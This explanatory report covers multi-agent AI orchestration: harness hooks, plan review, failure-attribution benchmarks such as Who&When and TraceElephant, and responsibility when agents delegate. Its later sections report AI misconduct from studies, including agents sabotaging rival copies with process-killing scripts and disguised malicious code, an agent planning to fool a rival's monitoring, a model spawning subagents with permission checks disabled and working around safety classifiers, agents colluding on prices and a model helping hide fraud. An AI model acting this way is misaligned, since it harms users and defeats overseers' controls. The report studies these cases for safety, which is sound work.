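The harness can limit the damage from a bad plan even if every agent follows it. In Claude Code, a user can set a small program to run before every tool call, including calls by subagents. One example in the documentation blocks any database command that would change data. This would stop a subagent from deleting a customer's records on a mistaken instruction, but it couldn't detect that the orchestrator had asked for the wrong customer's records. Limits on the number of agents and on nesting similarly restrict how much a flawed policy can do without improving its plans.

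### Faults at the top and at the bottom

In distributed computing, engineers have long known that a central coordinator keeps the parts of a system consistent but is also a single point of failure. Mieczkowski and colleagues found a related trade-off in their programming teams:

| Median result | Jobs assigned in advance | Agents chose their own jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra time the slowest agent took, compared with the average | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

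Agents that chose their own jobs overwrote one another's files and started work before the parts it depended on were ready. Teams with assigned jobs were more affected by a slow agent, because no other agent could take over its work.

The researchers assigned the jobs themselves, without mistakes, so the results show the benefit of a good central plan but provide little evidence about a bad one. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave fault tolerance, the ability to keep working when a part fails, to future work. Teams can also avoid conflicts without a plan fixed in advance. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that teams using adaptive task graphs had fewer file conflicts and repeated less work than peer teams, leader-worker hierarchies and teams with fixed task splits, and were at least as accurate.

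Older experiments did plant faults, and hierarchies lost the least performance when the faulty agent was a worker. Huang and colleagues made one worker faulty in six systems from 2023 and 2024, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Average performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the agent at the top, which always saw several answers to the same subtask and so could discard a bad one. An orchestrator that gives each of 100 subagents a different company to look up sees only one answer per company, so the 5.5% figure shouldn't be applied to a swarm of that kind.

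A faulty agent did more harm when it assigned the work than when it carried it out. On 164 programming problems, CAMEL solved 29.3% with a faulty assistant and 25.3% with a faulty instructor. MetaGPT solved 26.8% with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. These gaps are seven or eight problems each. Huang and colleagues classed CAMEL as flat and MetaGPT as a chain, so this comparison did not test a faulty agent at the top of a hierarchy.

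*OrchestraBench* (2026), a newer test, points the same way. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through a chain of dependent calculations, with a different kind of fault introduced in each set of 30 runs. Claude recovered every time a tool failed, by doing the arithmetic itself, but reached the right final answer in only 30% of runs when the delegated instruction was ambiguous. The gap narrowed when the same calculations were presented as a loan application passing through four roles. Claude then succeeded in 70% of runs with the failed tool and 40% with the ambiguous instruction. An agent can often see that a tool has failed, but it may have no way to check its guess about what an unclear instruction means.

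According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude Code restarts a stalled agent up to five times, each time from the same prompt. Another attempt will probably succeed if the subagent stalled by chance, but retrying doesn't correct a mistaken instruction in the prompt.

An orchestrator can also spread a subagent's error when it decides which results to accept. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), orchestrators favoured subagents based on their displayed model names. Swapping the names raised the measure of assigned scope from 64.2% to 79.1% and the rate at which orchestrators adopted the subagent's advice from 56.2% to 70.8%. When an orchestrator adopted an unsafe claim, the team carried out the dangerous action in 42.6% of tasks, compared with 12.2% when it did not.

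That also makes it a good place for a check. An independent check cut the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8% to 34.9%. Making the orchestrator consult all four subagents also reduced adoption, but brought in more support for the risky response as well as more evidence against it. Zhang lists a similar attack, in which a doctored summary leads the orchestrator to create the wrong subagent or assign the wrong task, and found no published defence that works through training.

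*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared teams with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. Each team had five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hidden orchestrator edited messages at three points, and the workers saw the edits as automatic policy updates. In a discussion of a coercive living arrangement, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher on what Fukui calls dissociation than teams with a visible leader. In a separate code review, every kind of team found at least one of three planted errors in every run.

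Fukui concludes that checking a team's output can miss changes within the team, but the experiment supports this only weakly. The dissociation score combines the share of private messages with counts of certain keywords, and an orchestrator told to stay behind the scenes will naturally write more in private. The code review was a different task from the discussion, and finding one error out of three was too easy to reveal a moderate drop in quality.

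### Reading and changing the plan

People can correct a bad plan if they see it in time. Zhang uses the term "mid-trace steerability" for a person's ability to inspect a half-finished run, change something and have the change carry forward sensibly.

Suppose 40 subagents are converting a company's records, and a manager notices that the orchestrator told them all to write dates with the month first. If the manager corrects one file, a later subagent may change it back, and correcting only the remaining assignments would leave the company with two date formats. The manager has to find the decision that caused the error and everything that depends on it. Zhang points out that assigning credit during training involves much the same problem.

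Stepping in is easier before the run starts. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Plan Mode in Claude Code, which lets the user review, edit and approve the whole plan before Claude acts. Anthropic introduced it partly because users tend to tune out repeated requests to approve single actions. In the same essay, Anthropic acknowledges that subagents "raise new questions about how users can understand and steer workflows".

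Dynamic workflows resolve some of those questions by putting the plan in a script. Before a run, the user can see its phases, read the code, edit it or cancel. This makes a model's plan about as readable as an old fixed-role framework. But in one example from the documentation, the script has an agent list the files in a folder, then starts a subagent for each one. A reader can check the instruction every subagent will get, but not how many subagents there will be or which files the first agent will miss.

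Whether anyone reads the script depends on the settings:

| Setting | When Claude Code asks for approval |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic acceptance of edits | Before every run of a newly written script |
| Auto | Before the first launch only, or never if "ultracode" is on |
| Bypass permissions | Never |
| Non-interactive runs | Never, though permission rules still apply |

Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* shows developers how to give a model similar freedom in their own products. The orchestration tool's description includes an instruction for the model to write and run a workflow for every substantial task without asking first. The harness still sets fixed limits on the number of subtasks.

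A user who approves one script also learns little about how the model will plan the next task, whereas one review of a fixed pipeline covers every later run. Users can get the same benefit by saving a script that worked and rerunning it. The saved script is much like a fixed-role framework, except that a model wrote it.

Once a workflow is running, the user can pause it, or stop or restart an agent, but can't give new instructions. To change the plan, the user stops the run, edits the script and has Claude launch it again. The new run reuses results from finished agents up to the first one whose instructions have changed. That agent runs again, and so do all those after it, even ones the change didn't affect. In the dates example, this would mean repeating some good work, but no subagent would go on following the old rule.

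With ordinary subagents, Claude decides each step as it goes, so there is no complete script to edit. Users' control then depends partly on when Claude checks in with them. Anthropic found that users interrupt Claude only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checks in about twice as often. Anthropic trains Claude to pause when a request is ambiguous, but Zhang found no method that trains an orchestrator to be steerable mid-run. Zhang suggests starting from techniques that estimate how much each message contributed to a result, since these could in principle also trace the effects of a person's edit.

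## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

To fix a team of agents that has failed, a developer first has to find out where it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and it usually means identifying one agent and one step as the cause. It resembles credit assignment during training, but a developer often has only one failed run to examine, whereas training can average over thousands.

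### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest correctable error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would reverse the failure:

t* = min { t : correcting the mistake at step t turns failure into success }

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return:

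t* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

These can lead to different agents. Take the shop owner who wanted helmets from EU factories, and suppose the team now has a reviewer who receives both the owner's request and the supplier's web page:

| Step | Agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for "EU suppliers" and leaves out the requirement about factories |
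| 2 | Search subagent | Recommends Company A, whose factory is in Vietnam |
| 3 | Reviewing subagent | Approves Company A, although the request and the page contradict each other |
| 4 | Harness | Submits the order automatically |

If the orchestrator had included the requirement, the search subagent would have looked for a different supplier, so the earliest correctable error is the orchestrator's omission at step 1. But the run could still have succeeded after that, because the reviewer had enough information to reject Company A. The point of no return is therefore the reviewer's approval at step 3.

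Both answers are useful to a developer, because better assignments would remove the source of this error and a better reviewer would also catch errors from other sources. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per run has to mark one of them wrong, and which one can depend on a tie-breaking rule. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding critical errors in long runs, prompts the model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, which would probably lead it to name the orchestrator.

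### Failures with two causes, or no decisive step

Suppose the owner also needs the helmets by 1 May. One subagent picks a supplier with a factory in Vietnam, and another books shipping that arrives in June. Each error is enough to cause the failure, so correcting only one doesn't reverse it. The helmets would still be either late or the wrong ones.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem by also correcting every later action. The supplier error then counts as decisive, but only because it came first. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the error whose correction would reduce the failure most, which doesn't clearly identify one error if the owner cares equally about both requirements.

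*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) divides blame among errors using the Shapley value, which some training methods use to divide credit. Correcting one error at a time would put full blame on both the orchestrator's omission and the reviewer's approval, and none on either the supplier error or the shipping error. The Shapley value gives each error half the blame in both cases. In an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, Shah's method gave those steps blame values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about zero. An even split is a sensible description of what happened, but it doesn't show which agent would be easier to fix.

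A failed run may also contain no step that made success impossible. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by a small model acting as a customer-service agent. They checked after every step whether the correct actions could still achieve the goal, and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 runs, or 11.1%. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible. The share of failures with such a step was much higher elsewhere, reaching 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. An orchestrator that stops too early could fail in the same way, even if every subagent did its job.

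Experts too disagree about which steps are at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failed runs, and their views differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start with code. *ASCon* (2026) labels each run with a set of faulty agents, their faulty steps and the kinds of failure. This seems to describe failures in a large team better than naming a single faulty agent, though it is harder to score.

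### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, the first widely used test of failure attribution, in May 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain before discussing them.

The researchers had GPT-4o diagnose the runs by reading their logs in one of three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table averages runs in which GPT-4o knew the right answer to the team's task and runs in which it didn't:

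| Method | Right agent, algorithm-generated | Right agent, hand-crafted | Right step, algorithm-generated | Right step, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

The paper's best overall accuracy was 53.5% for finding the agent, from reading the whole log, and 14.2% for finding the step, from reading one step at a time. On the hand-crafted logs, reading step by step used about five times as many tokens as reading the whole log.

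The algorithm-generated teams in Who&When are its closest match to teams that a model builds for itself, because a program assembled each one for a particular task. Who&When can't show whether they are easier to diagnose than the hand-crafted teams, because the two groups differ in several ways at once. The algorithm-generated logs have at most 10 steps, while the hand-crafted logs have 5 to 130 and all come from one system, Magentic-One. Step scores are higher on the algorithm-generated logs, but the faulty step is also easier to guess in a short log. Compared with a random guess, reading step by step did better on the hand-crafted logs (1.9 times chance) than on the algorithm-generated ones (1.1 times). Among the hand-crafted logs, accuracy also fell towards zero as the logs got longer.

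Random guessing is a weak baseline. According to Naagarajan and Streif, always naming the last step would be right for 12% of the hand-crafted logs, which is a higher accuracy than any method in the table achieves.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of algorithm-generated logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of hand-crafted ones. Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82.1% of the hand-crafted logs. The hand-crafted scores are all multiples of 1/28, so a single log can move a score by 3.6 points. The labels have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Still, the 14.2% figure clearly understates what current models can do.

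Zheng and colleagues also argue that small models hold more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. With the best prompt, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified 14.3% of the faulty steps in algorithm-generated logs, while a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations identified 47.6%. But the classifier, unlike the prompted model, was trained on labelled logs, so it may have learned where the labels tend to fall as well as signs of a mistake.

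### What a fuller trace adds

Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote, but not all the input it received. If the reviewer approves Company A, such a log may not show whether the reviewer received the supplier's web page. Chen, Wang and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of Who&When's failures, developers could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

In April 2026 they released TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with fuller records. Each trace begins with the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Each step then records which agent acted, the full text it received, what it wrote, and the inputs and results of its tool calls. The researchers gave GPT-4o tools for looking up individual steps, then removed parts of the record:

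| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| Without what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The full trace improved step accuracy by about 76% in relative terms, and agent accuracy by about 22%. Knowing which agents exist and what they do often narrows down which one caused the failure, but finding the exact step depends more on knowing what the agent had read when it acted.

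Early mistakes were still hard to find in Magentic-One, which has a central orchestrator. Accuracy in finding the decisive step was 8% when it came early in a run, 19% when it came in the middle and 52% when it came late. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad split of the task may have no visible effect until later work fails. Such mistakes are common enough to matter, since planners and orchestrators caused between 18% and 29% of the failures, depending on the system.

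Both benchmarks number the steps in one sequence and assume that only one agent acts at a time, which isn't true of a swarm. If 40 subagents start together and two make mistakes, which mistake came first may depend only on which web page loaded faster. Zhang's survey instead treats a run as a graph, which can show that neither subagent's work depended on the other's, whereas a numbered list suggests an order that had no effect on the result. Zhang has also published a machine-readable format for replayable orchestration traces.

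### Following dependencies through the log

A dependency graph links a step to the later steps it influenced. DCFA, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a language model to build one from the log. The model first lists suspicious steps, then links two steps if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses this graph to propose a decisive error.

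A second stage checks the proposal by imagining corrections. A model writes a corrected version of the run, and DCFA joins the corrected steps up to step i to the original steps after it. The model predicts the final answer that this mixed run would give. If S(i) is the similarity between that answer and the right one, the benefit of correcting step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

In one run, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. The web agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution at step 12. Correcting the earlier steps did not fully repair the result, so DCFA attributed the failure to step 12, which matches the benchmark's label.

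However, the mixed run keeps the original later steps, so the assistant's invented solution remains even after DCFA corrects step 8. Given complete definitions, the assistant might not have invented one. The calculation therefore tends to favour later errors, and only rerunning the team could show what would have happened.

Across six models, DCFA averaged 44.8% step accuracy on Who&When's algorithm-generated logs and 20.7% on its hand-crafted ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the strongest earlier method. Most of the gain came from the graph. Overall accuracy was 30.1% in about 32 seconds with the first stage alone, and 32.7% in about 300 seconds with the imagined corrections added.

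DCFA's best hand-crafted score was 24.1%, with GPT-5, while Opus 4.8 achieved 39.3% from a plain prompt. The two studies scored different sets of logs, so the results aren't directly comparable, but better models seem to have helped at least as much as better methods.

### Replaying the run with one step changed

A developer can also restore the run to just before a suspected mistake, change that step and let the agents continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several corrections this way and attributes the failure to that step if any of them leads to success. This is the most direct test of whether a correction works, but a single success is weak evidence because agents sometimes succeed by luck on another try.

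In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured that luck using 62 failures by single agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model chose one step and one replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. As a placebo, they also restored the same moment, repeated the original action and let the agent continue five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

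In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Most models proposed a better email at that step, which usually led to success in all five attempts, compared with one of five with the placebo. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, which did worse than the placebo: none of its five attempts succeeded, while three of the five placebo attempts did.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As a placebo, replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo, evaluators could have credited such recoveries to the diagnosis.

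A model that can diagnose a failed run afterward won't necessarily supervise one well as it happens. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points on these failures when it had the whole run, already known to have failed, but only 30.6 when it had to decide when to step in as the same runs unfolded.

Replay takes a lot of compute when developers don't know which steps to test. The failed runs in ReplayRCA averaged 66 steps, so testing one correction at every step, with five attempts and five placebos each, would take 660 partial reruns. For a swarm that uses Kimi K2.5's reported maximum of 1,500 coordinated steps, the same search would take 15,000 reruns, some of which would restart dozens of subagents. Developers therefore need a log reader or a graph to narrow down the candidate steps before they replay anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested up to three candidates per run and watched only the next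 three steps, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Randomness also makes the results hard to interpret. Shah points out that restarting from an early step gives every later step a new chance, so an unimportant early step can look influential because the agent happened to avoid its real mistake later on. Shah therefore chooses the latest step at which a fresh decision still makes a statistically clear difference. This is close to the point of no return, which strictly requires every continuation to fail, but it allows for a model that would recover once in a thousand attempts.

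A run restored from a saved state may not match the original. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the random number generator's position, and including it removed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend that replay studies report how often an unedited copy matches the original run. Their experiment used a fixed program instead of a language model, and hosted models can add randomness even at their most predictable setting.

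Some actions can't be replayed safely. A test environment can undo the helmet order, but restoring a real run won't cancel a contract with Company A.

### Does learned orchestration make blame harder?

Failures are probably harder to trace when a trained orchestrator creates its own subagents. A fixed-role framework has the same planner, coder and critic in every run, so developers can look for patterns across many failures. In Who&When, all three attribution methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused Magentic-One's failures, even though they did badly on individual logs. A trained orchestrator may create a "physics researcher" once and never use that role again, so developers would have too few runs with that role to find a pattern.

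Shared weights limit what a developer can do after tracing a failure to one agent. If the orchestrator and its subagents are all copies of one model, updating the weights to make the reviewer stricter would also change the orchestrator and every other subagent.

The orchestrator also writes the instructions an investigator would use to judge the subagents. Chen, Wang and colleagues blame a verifier only if it was responsible for catching the error. In a fixed-role framework, the developer's prompt defines that responsibility, but in the helmet run it depends on what the orchestrator told the reviewer. The reviewer failed if its instruction was "check this supplier against the owner's request". If it was "check that the price is under €40", the reviewer did what it was told and the orchestrator is to blame.

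However, delegation forces a model to write down part of its plan. A single agent can drop the factory requirement without leaving any sign of when it did, but an orchestrator has to write an assignment, and comparing "EU suppliers" with the owner's request shows what is missing. A trace of spawn calls and returned reports also supplies many of the links that DCFA has to infer from text. If the harness saved exactly what each subagent received, an investigator can rule out anything the subagent never saw.

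Separate contexts could also reduce the computation needed for replay. A developer could correct the search subagent's assignment, rerun that subagent and the steps that used its report, and keep the work of the other 99 subagents. This works only if the subagents didn't change shared files or exchange messages outside the record.

TraceElephant offers some evidence that unstable roles don't make failures harder to trace, at least when the harness has recorded everything. It includes Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and Magentic-One, whose roles are fixed. With full traces, GPT-4o found the right step in 30.6% of Captain-Agent's failures and 30.8% of Magentic-One's, and the right agent in 67.1% and 67.0%. Captain-Agent's traces were somewhat shorter, at about 20 model calls compared with 29, but the gap was much smaller than in Who&When.

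Captain-Agent isn't a trained orchestrator, though, and none of these benchmarks includes a swarm with hundreds of parallel subagents. When a developer is looking for the faulty step, the quality of the trace seems to matter more than who designed the team. Shared weights and learned habits matter more once the developer has found it and wants to prevent the same mistake.

### Why the policy took the step

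Suppose everyone agrees that the helmet order failed because the orchestrator left out the factory requirement. The orchestrator may have treated "EU supplier" as equivalent to that requirement. It may have learned to write short assignments because training penalised long ones. Or it may usually include such requirements and have missed this one by chance. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the trace looks the same in all three cases.

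Repeating the decision can help show whether the error was a chance event or a tendency. A developer could restore the state before step 1 and have the orchestrator write the assignment 100 times. If it drops the requirement twice, a check on the assignment may be enough. If it does so 90 times, the model has a tendency that will probably affect other customers too.

Changing what the model sees can then show what triggers the tendency. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four such changes: repairing an earlier error, attributing the same words to a different source, substituting neutral text of the same length, and inserting a new error. They cite an experiment in which the rate at which models openly corrected a wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when only the claim's apparent source was changed. A subagent might likewise question a claim on a web page but accept the same claim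 in its assignment.

These tests can show which input led to the mistake, but not how training made the model respond that way. To find that out, a developer would have to train a comparison model with one part of the training changed, as Liu and colleagues did when they removed the cost reward from E³-ORCH. Only Moonshot could repeat Kimi K2.5's training, though outsiders can rerun the model's decisions from its released weights.

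## Intent and responsibility when agents delegate to agents

A developer who traces a harmful run step by step may find that no subagent did anything wrong. Suppose a housing company tells an orchestrator to cut the average age of its open repair requests. The orchestrator creates three subagents in turn:

1. The first lists every request that has been open for more than 60 days.
2. The second emails those tenants, asks them to reply within two days if they still need the repair, and reports who replied.
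3. The third receives a list of requests headed "no longer needed" and closes them.

The list contains every tenant who didn't reply. The average drops within a week, and several tenants who rarely read email spend January without heating.

Each subagent acted acceptably given what it was told. The orchestrator caused the harm between the second and third assignments by treating silence as "no longer needed". A user with bad intentions could also exploit the subagents' limited view of the task by splitting a harmful request so that each sees only a harmless part. But the housing company asked for nothing harmful, so it is harder to say who, if anyone, intended the result.

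### Where the intent could lie

We can ask what a model intended without settling whether it has a mind. As a working definition, an agent intends a result if it chose its actions because they would bring about that result, and would otherwise have chosen different ones. By that test, the orchestrator almost certainly didn't intend to leave homes cold. It may have intended to lower the average by closing requests whether or not anyone had done the repair. Or it may have sincerely taken silence to mean the problem had gone away.

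A model's written reasoning is the obvious place to look for evidence of its intent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which judged the intent of single agents in simulated workplaces, treats that reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what actually drove the action. The paper also considers what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in nearby runs. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder mislead investors and removed a suspicious payment from a file, but never wrote that it was helping to conceal fraud. In a nearby run of the same scenario, it noticed that the founder's figure was misleading and refused to send it out. The model could evidently recognise the problem, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for the first run.

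Nearby runs would help in the housing case too. A developer could restore the run to just before the third assignment and tell the orchestrator that the company counts a request as open until someone has done the repair. If the orchestrator then stops closing unanswered requests, it was probably closing them to improve the average. If it closes just as many, it more likely believed they were out of date. A second test could add a note that a third of the tenants don't use email. If the orchestrator still closes the requests, it had the information it needed to foresee the harm. Neither test would reveal much about the third subagent, which would receive the same list and close the requests on it every time.

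The intent might instead lie in the instructions. The company asked for a lower number when it wanted faster repairs, which was careless but not malicious. If the manager who wrote the instructions knew that closing old requests would count as success and hoped it would happen, the intent was the manager's, even if the orchestrator worked out the details.

Training is another candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some practice environments for computer use inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that the habit spread to other computer-use environments. Anthropic audited the environments and removed the faulty ones from later training. Nobody at the company wanted a model that guesses passwords, so it would be odd to say Anthropic intended this. But Anthropic chose the environments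 and could fix them, which seems enough to make it responsible. An orchestrator could learn to close unanswered requests in the same way, if its training rewarded lower averages and no grader checked the repairs.

Sometimes intent is hard to find anywhere. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game as competing sellers, each with the same wholesale costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and an investigator could quote the messages in which they did so. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Buyers still faced sellers who didn't compete, but each agent had only set a price that made sense given the others' prices.

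### Three agents and one codebase

A safety test usually gives one model a task and grades what it does. All three housing subagents would pass such a test, because the harm depends on how their work fits together. Other agents can also put a model in situations it would never face alone. Anthropic studied one such situation in its August 2026 experiment on conflicting goals, which it based on behaviour it had seen in real use.

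Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model a virtual machine each and asked them to convert a program on a fourth machine from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

Every model it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would leave it alone. Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access and called the idea "Very aggressive, potentially harmful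 to real colleagues", but kept considering it because an endless fight would make the live system unusable.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to settle the conflict. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

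The agents' reasoning clearly shows an intent to sabotage, but their instructions were only to carry out an ordinary software conversion. The sabotage arose because a persistent agent met an obstacle and took it for an enemy, so testing one copy on the same job without a rival would probably have revealed nothing unusual.

The 98% figure is a large improvement, but a truce isn't always a good outcome for the agents' users. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents locked the others out before making peace. In several others, they held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losers conceded politely and abandoned what their users had asked for, so the agents had settled a dispute between their users without consulting them. Agents did better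 in many of the truces with various models, where they removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally follow from greater intelligence or from the alignment of individual agents. The experiment supports this for peers with incompatible instructions. These agents weren't subagents of one orchestrator, which would normally detect that it had assigned three languages to one program. The closest case in an orchestrated team is the clash between planners in Cursor's swarm, but those planners had a common goal.

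### What developers have reported about subagents

The most direct evidence of misconduct through delegation comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents with their permission checks disabled, which gave them more freedom than the model itself was supposed to have. Anthropic reports that the model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

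Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in these cases. The subagent did not remove its own checks and may have had no indication that any were missing, so a log of its actions could look normal. The fault lies in the orchestrator's spawn call and in the harness that allowed it. A harness could prevent this by never giving a subagent more permissions than the agent that created it has.

These launches, together with cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. (A completion is one response from the model.) Rates that low can still matter for large teams. Suppose the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion carried the same independent risk. A run in which 100 agents each produced 50 completions would then have a chance of

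1 − 0.9999^5,000 ≈ 39%

of containing at least one such case. The true figure for disabled checks must be lower, since 0.01% is a ceiling for all these behaviours combined, and they probably cluster in certain tasks. But a rate per completion understates how often a user of a large team would meet the problem.

Pre-release tests may miss such behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another for misconduct, has "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios" and of very long tasks. Results for one model also may not carry over to the next. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists multi-agent tasks among the areas where that model behaves differently from Opus 5.

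*Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, offers some encouraging evidence. It mentions that staff who tried the model praised its resilience to wrong conclusions from subagents. Such an orchestrator might have questioned a report that treated silence as consent. In the housing case, though, the second subagent's report was accurate and the orchestrator made the mistake.

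Anthropic also published an investigation of incidents in which its models took real offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. These incidents provide little evidence about delegation, because Anthropic found that each involved a single Claude instance that never tried to coordinate with other agents.

### Making subagents question their orders

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers the broadest proposal for accountable delegation. It argues that a delegator hands over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. It recommends that each handover state what authority and responsibility are being transferred, the limits of the role, and the purpose of the work.

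They borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that a worker carries out without thinking them over. They argue that for current models, the zone covers almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. If A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because no agent questions it. The third housing subagent was well inside its zone when it closed the requests.

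Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means an agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough in context to warrant challenging the delegator or asking a person. They also want stricter safeguards for actions that are hard to undo, including "liability firebreaks", points where responsibility can't simply pass down the chain. In the housing example, an agent might have to get a person's approval before closing any request that a tenant hadn't confirmed.

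The main difficulty is that a subagent can only question what it can see, and the phrase "no longer needed" wasn't ambiguous to the subagent that received it. Giving it the emails and the original request would have exposed the mistake, but would also have used up some of the context that delegation saves. Questions also interrupt somebody when the order is fine. If 300 subagents had one assignment each and asked an unnecessary question in one of every 20 assignments, the run would cause 15 interruptions. Reserving questions for irreversible actions seems the most practical approach.

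Another objection is that responsibility may not mean the same thing for software as it does for a person. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) compares a scientist with an AI agent, each trying to rescue a failed set of physics simulations on a supercomputer. The scientist knows that a reckless shortcut could affect their own future, which discourages them from taking it. If the agent takes the shortcut, people afterwards investigate, change its permissions or replace it, but the agent itself does not bear these consequences. Anthropic similarly observes that agents enter markets with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

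Training is a partial substitute, since a developer can penalise reckless shortcuts to make them less likely. But this only changes a later version of the model, and only if the developer hears about the case and can reproduce it. Meanwhile, an injured tenant cannot claim compensation from a subagent, even if a record says it "accepted responsibility".

### Naming an owner for every agent

Identity schemes avoid this problem by tying each agent to a person. In the scheme from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), every agent has a digital identifier and a human owner who is accountable for it. The owner issues a credential that states what the agent may do and for how long. For example, an owner might allow an agent to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Because the credential is bound to that agent, another agent can't use it.

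A subagent therefore needs its own credential, and all the subagents must share one limit. If Alice's agent created ten subagents and each received the same $50,000 limit, together they could trade $500,000. To enforce a shared limit, some system must track their combined trading while they all work at once.

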